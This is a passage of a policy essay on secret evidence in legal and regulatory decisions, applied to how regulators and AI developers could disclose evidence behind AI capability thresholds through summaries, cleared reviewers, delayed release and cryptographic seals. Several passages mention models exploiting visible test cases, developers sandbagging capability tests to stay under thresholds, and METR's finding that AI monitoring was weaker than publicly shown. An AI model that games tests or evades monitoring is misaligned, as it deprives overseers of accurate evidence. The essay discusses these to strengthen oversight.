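These rights come from the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution, which applies when the government deprives someone of life, liberty or property. The clause offers little protection against a general rule. In 1915 the Supreme Court heard a complaint from a property owner in Denver, where officials had raised the taxable value of all property by 40% without giving the owner a hearing. Justice Holmes answered that when a rule affects more than a few people, they can't all have a direct say in it. He said they are protected instead by their power, "immediate or remote", over those who make the rule.

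If officials singled out a developer's model under a secret threshold, the developer might be in a similar position to Ralls. It could ask for the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply if the decision deprived it of property. A foreign developer with no substantial ties to the United States probably couldn't. A developer that objected to the threshold itself, or a hospital that thought the threshold was too lax, would have to rely mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act.

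The D.C. Circuit's cases give rights to whoever loses property, not to the people a safety rule protects. By Mathews's standard, those priorities are partly wrong. The distinction makes sense for a court, which can't hear everyone a rule affects, but less sense as a guide to what a regulator should publish, since one unclassified summary can serve everybody.

### The European minimum

The European Court of Justice has set a higher minimum for individuals. *ZZ* (June 2013) concerned a French and Algerian national who had lived in Britain for about fifteen years. In 2005 the British government refused to let him back in on security grounds, and a tribunal upheld the decision largely on evidence that he couldn't see. The European court held that he must learn at least "the essence of the grounds" against him. The government could still withhold the evidence itself if it proved to a judge that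 disclosure would endanger national security, for example by exposing an informant.

*Kadi II*, decided in July 2013, addressed what happens when an authority won't show its evidence to the court. The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a United Nations committee had listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda. He received a short summary of the reasons and denied them in detail. The court held that the freeze needed at least one reason that was specific enough to answer and had a solid factual basis. An authority needn't produce all its evidence, but judges will ignore whatever it withholds from them. Kadi won because the EU had produced no evidence to rebut his denials.

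Under these two European rulings, a person always gets the gist of the reasons, and a judge gets enough evidence to check them. In the United States, someone who faces an entirely classified case may have no right to the gist, because the D.C. Circuit has left that question open. The European rulings protect named people, but the EU's duty to state reasons applies to general rules too. An EU body that based a threshold on secret evidence would therefore still have to explain its main grounds, even if nobody outside it could check them.

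### Closed hearings in Britain

A judge who reads a file alone has nobody to point out its weaknesses. Britain tries to solve this with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded person in a closed hearing. Parliament created the system in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights criticised the way Britain deported people on security grounds. In 2013, Parliament made closed hearings available in most civil cases.

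A special advocate can challenge the evidence and argue that the government should disclose more of it. But after reading it, she generally can't discuss the case with the person she represents unless the court permits it. If the evidence places him in a certain city on a certain day, she can't ask him where he was. The House of Lords reduced this problem in 2009. It ruled that people the government had placed under strict controls as suspected terrorists must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates useful instructions, even if the government had to reveal something it wanted to hide. British courts require less disclosure in some other kinds of case.

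In 2011 a large group of special advocates told the government that closed hearings were inherently unfair and that their own role didn't fix this. Still, an advocate who can't consult a client is better than no advocate. That restriction would also be less of a handicap in a dispute about a capability threshold than in a terrorism case, because the main questions would be about tests rather than a person's movements. The advocate would need expert help to argue about the tests, though.

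*Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013) is a good reason to be sceptical when a government says a court must see its secret evidence. The Treasury had shut an Iranian bank out of Britain's financial markets because of Iran's nuclear programme. At the government's request, the UK Supreme Court held the first closed hearing in its history to consider a secret judgment from a lower court. Lord Neuberger said afterwards that nothing in it could have affected the decision. The bank won, mainly because the Treasury hadn't explained in public why it had singled out this bank when others posed much the same risk.

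### What a judge reading alone can miss

The D.C. Circuit said in *Fares* that mistakes are especially likely when the government relies on evidence that the other side can't probe. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Rakhimov v. Gacki* (2020) shows how hard such evidence is to fight. The Treasury had accused Gafur Rakhimov, from Uzbekistan, of helping a criminal network called Thieves-in-Law. It gave him a 17-page memorandum in which all nine paragraphs about his work with the network were blacked out, so although he could offer evidence of his own, he could hardly rebut those paragraphs. The judge read the classified version, found that it contained further evidence of the connection, and upheld the decision. He added that Rakhimov had given him no basis to think otherwise, except by claiming that the record was insufficient on its face.

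The judge also followed precedent requiring courts to be particularly deferential on national security. Deference makes some sense, because judges know less than intelligence officers about foreign threats. But review may not add much when a judge has heard only one side and then defers to it.

Closed review should catch gaps in reasoning, like the one in *State Farm*, more often than technical mistakes, like the sampling error in the cement tests. A judge reading the record behind an AI threshold could notice that officials had ignored an obvious alternative, but she might not realise that the evaluators had given a model too few attempts.

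Officials also classify too much. *Secrets and Security* (Koppuzha, 2017) cites two senior American officials who estimated in 2004 that almost half of classified documents were overclassified. It also reports that the number of documents classified each year rose from 23 million in 2008 to 95 million in 2012, though part of that increase comes from a change in how agencies counted electronic documents. Koppuzha argues that the D.C. Circuit's rule makes the problem worse, because an agency that has to disclose only unclassified evidence can disclose less by classifying more. The incentive is real, but it's hard to tell how often officials act on it, because the proof would usually be classified too.

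Koppuzha prefers the Ninth Circuit's approach. In 2012 that court ruled against the Treasury for telling an Islamic charity only one of three reasons for freezing its assets, and said the agency could have provided a summary or shown the evidence to a cleared lawyer. *Fares*, decided a year after her article, narrowed the difference between the two courts because the D.C. judges cited the Ninth Circuit with approval and treated both options as open to future challengers. Neither option stops agencies from overclassifying in the first place, and preventing that requires a judge who is willing to ask why each passage is secret.

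### Secret evidence and secret law

Everyone in these cases could at least read the law the government was applying. Secret law is a more serious problem, because people can't campaign to change a rule they don't know.

A public statute can still produce secret law if its interpretation is classified. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves national security surveillance and at that time almost always heard only the government, accepted that this could include the records of nearly every phone call in the United States. It reasoned that investigators might need to search all of them to find the few that mattered. The public couldn't know of this interpretation until Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders in June 2013. In May 2015 a federal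 appeals court in New York heard arguments from both sides in public and held that the statute didn't authorise the programme.

The next month, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act. The Director of National Intelligence must now review each surveillance court opinion that contains a significant interpretation of the law, and publish as much of it as practicable. If national security requires the government to withhold even a redacted version, it must publish a summary of the interpretation. The Act also provides for outside lawyers to advise the court in cases that raise new or significant questions. The executive branch still decides which opinions are significant and how much of them to redact. In 2021 the Supreme Court declined to consider whether the public has a constitutional right to see the opinions.

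The Act's distinction would work well for capability thresholds. The facts of a surveillance operation may have to stay secret, but the meaning of "relevant" usually doesn't. A regulator could publish its definition of a dangerous cyber capability and keep the test results secret, much as the NRC published the kinds of attack but withheld the numbers.

A threshold whose definition only officials knew would be closer to the surveillance court's ruling on phone records. If officials told the developers privately, the developers could comply, as the nuclear plants do. But nobody else could tell whether the threshold was strict or lax, or whether officials had changed it. Some parts of a definition might help an attacker, as would the number of raiders a nuclear plant must be able to repel. Officials could withhold those parts, explain why, and publish the rest.

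## Which evidence for an AI capability threshold can be published

Some of the evidence for a capability threshold would be dangerous to publish, but much of it wouldn't, so a regulator has to decide whether to publish each piece. Biologists faced a similar problem in 2011 with two papers about flu.

### The bird-flu papers

Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1, a bird-flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread between people. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

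The US government had helped pay for the research. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

Flu researchers and health officials had good uses for those details, such as checking whether wild viruses were acquiring the same mutations. The government therefore needed a way to send the details only to them, but it never built one. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 saw no quick way to do it and preferred publishing both papers in full after a delay. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in Malta months earlier, so some of the information was already public.

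The board met again on 29 and 30 March. Members read the revised papers, heard from Fouchier and Kawaoka, and received a classified briefing. This time they unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12–6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further clarification. The board explained that the revised papers didn't seem to contain anything that would immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

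Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained to the National Institutes of Health in April that officials had designed the agenda and chosen the speakers to produce this result. He thought the board had heard too much from people with a stake in the research. The institutes denied his accusation.

The board's original distinction between conclusions and methods was sensible, and it failed largely because nobody could get the methods to the people who needed them. Osterholm's complaint is also relevant to any board that sets an AI threshold. People who can't see the evidence can still judge how a board considered it if the board publishes who briefed it and whether anyone argued the other side.

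### A reporting standard that allows for secrets

AI developers usually publish their test results in a model report, also called a system card, when they release a new model. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what these reports should disclose about chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and campaign groups, and settled on 28 criteria, including what danger a test relates to, how many questions it has, who marked the answers, how well human experts did, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it.

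STREAM grades how well tests are reported, not how good they are, so a developer could get full marks for a clear account of a bad test. The account would still be useful, because readers could tell that the test was bad.

A developer can leave out a sensitive detail without losing marks if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. This is much easier to arrange than the flu board's plan, because the detail goes to one reviewer rather than to laboratories around the world. It also achieves less, since other scientists can't check the work or build on it. The developer decides what counts as sensitive, so it would help if the reviewer's statement also covered whether the detail needed to be withheld.

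### Sorting the evidence

The case for a threshold has roughly eight elements. The table gives a judgment about whether each can usually be published, though a particular result could be an exception.

| Element | Would publishing it help an attacker? | Would it help a developer game the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | No, if described as a broad category | No |
| Actor assumed | Hardly | No |
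| Type of test | No | Slightly |
| Test items | Often, especially with the answers | Yes |
| Methods used to draw out ability | Yes for ways around safeguards, mostly no for the rest | No, it exposes weak testing |
| Scores | Sometimes, for a model people can already use | Slightly |
| Uncertainty | No | No |
| Tolerance for error | No | No |

A regulator can publish the general kind of harm it fears, such as attacks on hospital computers or AI help with making a biological weapon, because attackers already know about both. California's SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Naming a specific pathogen or brand of control system is riskier because it could point attackers towards a weakness.

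STREAM asks developers to state which actors they are worried about. Its sample answer describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. Unlike the number of attackers a nuclear plant must be able to repel, these details are hardly worth hiding, because a group with $16,000 would gain almost nothing from learning that evaluators assumed $15,000. It might infer that the developer built its safeguards mainly to stop amateurs, but a serious group would probably suspect that already.

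The format of a test can change its result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a test on solving problems in virology experiments. OpenAI used a version in which the model picked one correct answer, and its o3 model scored 59%, the same as the older o1. The test's designers later used a harder version that required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only the first result might have concluded that the newer model was no more dangerous. Publishing the format gives an attacker no information about virology.

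**Test items** are the hardest evidence to publish. A question about weaponising a pathogen may contain dangerous information, and a correct answer almost certainly does. Publishing the items also spoils the test. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn that models can score better than they should on questions they have already seen, and cite cases in which models exploited visible test cases instead of doing the task. A developer trying to stay below a threshold could also use published items to push its model's score down.

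Evaluators can still publish a single example question. STREAM gives an invented one that omits the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps but shows that the question asks for a detailed procedure and is about average in difficulty for the test. Evaluators could publish more questions once they stop using them, but only the harmless ones, because the others would still be dangerous to release.

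Evaluators can get very different scores from the same model by giving it more time, better tools or more attempts, or by finding ways around its safeguards. A working method of defeating safeguards is an obvious thing to withhold, at least until the developer has fixed the problem. But disclosing the time limit, the tools and the number of attempts usually doesn't help anyone carry out an attack.

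Publishing these ordinary details also makes tests harder to game. A developer that tests its own model can get a low score by not trying very hard, and readers can detect this only if they know what it tried. Under the STREAM criteria, developers should therefore report the testing budget, a description of the prompts, and the results of any major variations on the test.

Publishing a model's high score on a capability test can attract attackers, as can publishing a close vote not to restrict the model, so a regulator might withhold the score until the model has stronger safeguards. The risk is small if nobody outside the company can use the model. McCaslin and colleagues recommend publishing the best score as well as the average in most cases, because one dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm.

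A developer can usually disclose the uncertainty in its test results safely. If it reports a perfect record, it should also report the number of runs. Ten successes in ten runs don't prove that a model always works, because a model that succeeds 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting that result. Faults in the test and disagreements among the evaluators are also usually safe to describe in general terms, and learning that a result was a fluke might even discourage an attacker.

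A regulator can publish its tolerance for error as a cost ratio without revealing technical secrets. Stelling and colleagues point out that stating the tolerance also makes it easier to notice when a company lowers its standards. They found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

Developers sometimes score tests in a way that favours one kind of error over another without saying so. During tests of its abilities, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes refused dangerous requests, which could mean that it was unwilling or unable to help. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026), OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, which risks overestimating the model's abilities in order to avoid missing a real one. Lena considers this defensible, but objects that the system card doesn't identify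 it as a choice about which error to prefer. OpenAI could have added a sentence disclosing this choice without helping anyone misuse the model.

### Cyber tests and biology tests

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that models try to break into. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

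The institute also disclosed why the result might overstate the danger. It had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. A sceptic can use these facts to argue that a real company would be harder to attack. The $168 cost also matters, because almost anyone who got past the safeguards could afford to try. An attacker could not learn from any of this how to break into a network.

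Biology disclosures have been less informative. Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they summarised, but no report met the other seven. None gave an example question or fully explained how the evaluators had drawn out the model's abilities, and none clearly stated what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

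The companies omitted different things, which suggests that danger wasn't the main reason. Google DeepMind published confidence intervals for the virology test but no scores for human experts, and OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's results and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison isn't quite fair. Anthropic described one of its private tests as 33 questions on biological weapons and the steps towards making them, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or complicated plans.

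These reports are now old, and companies may have improved since. But biology evaluators also have a harder job. The British institute could build a whole network and let a model attack it, but nobody can ethically test a model by letting it help make a weapon. So biology evaluators have to rely on indirect evidence such as written questions, and readers need to know more about those questions to judge what the scores mean.

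Some biological evidence may also need to stay secret for longer than most cyber evidence. If a model finds a flaw in real software, the software's maker can usually fix it, and evaluators can publish the details once most users have installed the fix. The human body's vulnerabilities can't be fixed in the same way. A regulator could therefore promise to release much of its cyber evidence on a schedule, but it might have to withhold some biological evidence for decades.

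### What companies may withhold by law

California was the first American state to turn these choices into law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they define and assess their capability thresholds. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. If they make a significant change to the framework, they must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

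AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) allows redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away, and keep the full version for five years. Under this rule, the Federal Communications Commission would have had to explain what was on its blacked-out pages, which would have been awkward because the information on them supported caution.

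The exception for trade secrets is much broader than the one for public safety, because a company could use it to withhold its testing methods even if publishing them would endanger nobody. The required summaries can also contain little detail, since the bill doesn't set any particular standards for these disclosures, according to a California State Assembly analysis from September 2025. A developer that writes very little may have nothing to redact, and therefore no redactions to justify.

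California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. But Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Developers send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the public can't obtain these through California's public records law.

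New York's original law went further, requiring developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to two state authorities and hire an independent auditor every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text on the New York State Senate website contains neither requirement, and its redaction rule is almost word for word the same as California's.

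Another law firm's guide, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, calls the two states' frameworks and transparency reports identical, but one small difference in wording could matter. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" subjects such as thresholds, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" them. Two vague paragraphs about a company's thresholds would be harder to defend in New York.

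In the EU, the regulator receives more information than the public. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models. They publish only summaries of these documents, and only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce the risk. They can remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents, test models itself and ask for corrective measures, as Martino Lena notes.

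She argues that access isn't enough, because the code mostly lets developers decide which choices to justify and how thoroughly. She proposes that the AI Office publish its own list of the points at which developers make value judgments, and that each developer explain its choice at every point. The list wouldn't guarantee good explanations, but everyone could see when a developer hadn't given one.

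California is now deciding how to apply its law. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that under the law, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify what the companies tell them. They think the choice of how detailed the frameworks should be will shape the system for years.

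The sorting above suggests that disclosure requirements should differ by element. Developers have almost no good reason to be vague about the harm, the actor, the type of test, the uncertainty or their tolerance for error, so regulators could insist on detail there. For test items and ways around safeguards, a redacted example and an outside reviewer's statement may be the most that anyone can safely publish. SB 53 only encourages developers to follow the industry's best practices in their transparency reports, so California might need a new law to require these disclosures. New York may not, because its act lets the new oversight office consider additional publication requirements.

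These laws cover thresholds that companies set for themselves. A government that sets its own threshold could follow the same redaction rule, but would have a weaker excuse for redacting information because it has no trade secrets of its own to protect.

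## Checking reasons whose evidence stays secret

A board that withholds its evidence can still publish a summary, but readers can't see what the summary leaves out. American intelligence agencies published a badly misleading summary in October 2002, a week before Congress voted to authorise war with Iraq.

### The estimate on Iraq

The agencies had just finished a classified National Intelligence Estimate, which stated their joint judgment on Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. On 4 October they released a public version, known as the White Paper. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) and concluded that the White Paper had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public.

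Many of the differences were only a few words long. In the classified version the agencies wrote "we judge" that Iraq had continued its weapons programmes, and in the public version they wrote simply that it had. When they estimated the size of Iraq's chemical stockpile for officials, they first admitted that they had little specific information about it, but they left that admission out of the public estimate.

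The White Paper also played down disagreements. Most agencies thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. The Energy Department, which had the government's main enrichment experts, and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the tubes were probably for something else. The White Paper attributed this view to "some" specialists without naming either department. It also left out Air Force intelligence's doubt that Iraq was developing small drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents. Readers would probably have taken both dissents more seriously if they had known who held them.

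The need to protect sources doesn't explain most of these changes. In July 2003, four months after the invasion, the White House declassified the estimate's main judgments, including its caveats and named dissents.

Even a faithful summary would have been wrong. The committee also found that most of the major judgments in the classified estimate were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. Anyone with access to both documents could have spotted the missing caveats in an afternoon, but it took a much longer inquiry to find that the estimate itself was mistaken.

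### Cleared reviewers

A cleared reviewer is an outsider who may read withheld evidence and report on it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has done this several times for Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the full and redacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. For a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

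Withheld passages can change a reviewer's mind. In August 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. It left specific weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public report to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. METR read the internal version and gave its view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples withheld from the public had led it to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

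Someone who read only the public report could therefore have reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. The difference matters because good monitoring might also work on the next model, whereas limited ability is no reassurance about a more capable one. METR could tell the public this without describing the examples.

A reviewer can also catch plain mistakes. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, partly on the basis of a staff survey, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and the argument too weak to support the conclusion. It still accepted the conclusion because evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, supported it.

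The weak point is the reviewer's independence. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, but readers of a review published under such terms can't tell whether the company has blocked others. METR got somewhat better terms for a larger project, in which its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material.

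METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR about what the missing evidence showed.

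Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also lists several disclosures METR made about its own position. Anthropic had dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies if it criticised redactions. A reviewer of a government threshold would face similar pressure if the agency that set the threshold also decided who got a clearance.

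The most valuable thing such a reviewer can publish may be a statement of where it disagrees with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders can understand that disagreement and ask the company about it without seeing the secret evidence.

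### Two warnings about encryption

When publication is safe, it's a stronger check than any reviewer. On 16 November 2026 Anthropic gave several independent cryptographers a set of AI-discovered results about lattice cryptography, a leading way of protecting data against future quantum computers, including a new quantum attack. Anthropic published everything on 30 November. The cryptographers, working as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), released their *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. They wrote that, against the current US standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which are already far out of reach. They expected the attack to improve and recommended using the highest security level each application can support.

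Others could check the group's claim for themselves. A day later, Ryan (2026) published his own analysis for the security firm Trail of Bits, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, and also found that the attack doesn't break lattice cryptography.

That same week, US officials urged organisations to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption because of other, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, reports that Amazon, Apple and OpenAI joined the National Security Agency in calling for a fast switch. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Britain's cyber agency confirmed that these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's papers, and US officials said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The public can't judge how serious the discoveries are, and a second agency's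 confirmation is only slightly better evidence than the first agency's word.

The secrecy is easy to defend, since revealing a way to break encryption that people still rely on would be very dangerous. But outsiders can check part of the advice without seeing the method. CIRG also recommended continuing the switch, because a quantum computer could break today's older systems with far fewer resources than the new lattice attack needs. Public evidence supports the switch, so readers have to take only the extra urgency on trust. A regulator could similarly state how much of its decision on a threshold would stand without the secret tests.

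### Telling a legislature in confidence

In a 2020 dispute over the European Central Bank's bond purchases, Germany tried something close to Lazar's idea of explaining secret decisions to the public's representatives.

From 2015 the ECB bought more than €2 trillion of public-sector bonds to bring inflation back up towards its target. The purchases also affected savers, house prices, banks and the cost of government borrowing. On 5 May 2020 the German Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the ECB hadn't shown the programme was proportionate, because it hadn't shown that it had weighed these effects against the benefits. The EU's Court of Justice had approved the programme in 2018, but the German judges refused to follow that ruling. They gave the ECB three months to justify the programme in a new decision, or the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to stop taking part.

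This was awkward for the ECB, which answers to the EU's courts, not Germany's. Its council discussed proportionality at its June meeting and published an account of the discussion. It also let the Bundesbank pass non-public documents to the German government and parliament. On 2 July, about a week later, the Bundestag voted that the ECB had met the German court's requirements.

Some of the original complainants asked the court to enforce its ruling. In an order of 29 April 2021, the judges rejected their applications as inadmissible. They added that the government and parliament had room for judgment in assessing the ECB's explanation and hadn't clearly exceeded it. The order closed the matter, although the judges never ruled that the ECB's reasoning was right in every respect.

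Parliament received confidential documents, while the public saw only how it voted. This is better than nothing, because members from opposing parties could read the documents and object. But a week isn't long to study technical papers, and most parties had a strong reason to accept the explanation, since rejecting it could have forced the Bundesbank out of a programme covering the whole euro area. Outsiders also couldn't be sure how much of the confidential reasoning dated from 2015 and how much was added later to justify the decision.

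Legislators also have to read what they receive. Every member of Congress could have read the full Iraq estimate, with its caveats and dissents, before voting on the war, but the Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary. A committee that oversees an AI threshold would need a few technical staff with clearances to read the whole file and tell members which parts matter most. It would also need permission to publish its conclusion even when the agency disagrees.

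### Release after a fixed delay

Some secrets are dangerous to reveal only for a while, so a board can promise to publish them later. Knowing that the record will come out can also make officials more careful when they decide, as with the Federal Reserve's delayed release of its meeting transcripts.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, shows how to make the promise credible. The team reports each flaw privately to the software's maker and normally allows 90 days for a fix. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days so that people can install the update, then publishes the details. If the maker misses the deadline, the team can grant a short extension but usually publishes anyway, so the maker can't keep the flaw secret by doing nothing.

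Deadlines work less well when the officials with something to hide can postpone them. In 1992 Congress ordered the government to release all its records on the assassination of President Kennedy within 25 years, unless the president certified that further delay was necessary. The deadline was October 2017, but Presidents Trump and Biden both postponed the release of some files, and Trump didn't order full release until January 2025. Some of the postponements may have had good reasons, but the public couldn't check them.

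A threshold board could instead place the burden on whoever wants to keep its evidence secret. Its record would become public on a set date unless someone outside the board agreed in writing that a particular passage was still dangerous to publish.

Even evidence released on schedule comes too late to correct the decision. The declassified Iraq judgments told the public what it should have known before the war, but they were released after the invasion. An old AI test record could still show whether the board's predictions came true, which is a good reason to trust or distrust its next threshold. Officials might also clean up the file before anyone sees it, and a fixed release date doesn't prevent that.

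### Sealing the record on decision day

Cryptography can prevent that kind of tidying. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The widely used SHA-256 function always produces 64 characters, which begin 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". Nobody knows a practical way to work out an unknown file from its string, or to find two different files that produce the same string.

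A board could use this to create a sealed record:

1. On the day of the decision, it puts its full reasons, evidence and dissents into one file, *m*.
2. It generates a long random number, *r*.
3. It publishes the hash of *r* followed by *m*, and keeps *r* and *m* secret.
4. Later it reveals both, to the public or to a cleared reviewer.
5. Anyone who has them recomputes the hash. If it matches the published one, the file is the same as on decision day, down to the last comma.

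The random number *r* prevents guessing. Suppose the file contained only a secret pass mark, a whole number from 0 to 100. Without *r*, an outsider could hash all 101 possibilities in less than a second and see which one matched. If *r* is 256 bits long, the outsider would also have to guess *r*, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

The hash also makes it impractical for the board to swap the file later without detection. A dishonest board would need to prepare two versions with the same hash, which takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts by the best known general method. A system making a billion billion attempts per second would need about ten trillion years.

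With a single hash, the board has to reveal everything or nothing. A better method is to hash each passage separately, with its own random number, and publish all the hashes. The board could then reveal its reasoning and the dissents after a year, keep a pathogen's name secret, and let people confirm that it hadn't altered the passages it released. Readers could also see how many passages were withheld.

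If the ECB had sealed its internal analysis in 2015 by publishing a hash of it, the bank could later have shown the Bundestag exactly which arguments it had considered at the time. A seal would not have helped with the Iraq White Paper, because nobody had altered the classified estimate. The public version didn't match it. A cleared reviewer could catch such a mismatch by comparing the sealed file with the summary, then publish her opinion along with the file's hash. When the file came out, anyone could confirm that she had read the real one.

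A board could cheat by sealing two contradictory records and later opening the more flattering one, so it should publish exactly one set of hashes per decision, somewhere it can't edit afterwards. Starting in 1995, the company Surety did this for its customers' documents by printing a hash in the *New York Times* every week. A board could also falsely claim to have lost the file or the random number. Cryptography can't prevent this, but a law could require the board to deposit copies with a court or an auditor.

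Hash functions also become less secure over time. SHA-1, an American standard from 1995, was still widely used in 2017 when researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A board that seals a record for 25 years should rehash it with a newer function whenever experts begin to doubt the current one, before anyone breaks it.

### Proving that officials applied a secret test as stated

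A seal shows that a test stayed the same, but not that officials used it properly. Zero-knowledge proofs can help show proper use, because they let one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and your friend is colour-blind and doubts that they differ. He holds them behind his back, secretly swaps them or doesn't, shows them again, and asks you whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you would be right half the time by luck. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he should be convinced that the colours differ, though he still doesn't know which ball is red.

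Computer scientists can now make such proofs about long calculations, and some have designed ways to use them to check secret government actions. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017), Shafi Goldwasser and Sunoo Park proposed that an agency publish commitments, such as hashes, to its secret rules and to records of what it did. It could then prove that its actions followed the rules without revealing either. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), Frankle, Park and colleagues designed a system for the orders that American judges issue for electronic surveillance. Judges, police and technology companies would each commit to records of what they had done and prove that their accounts were consistent. The public would also get overall statistics. The researchers built a working version and found it could run fast enough for the whole federal court system.

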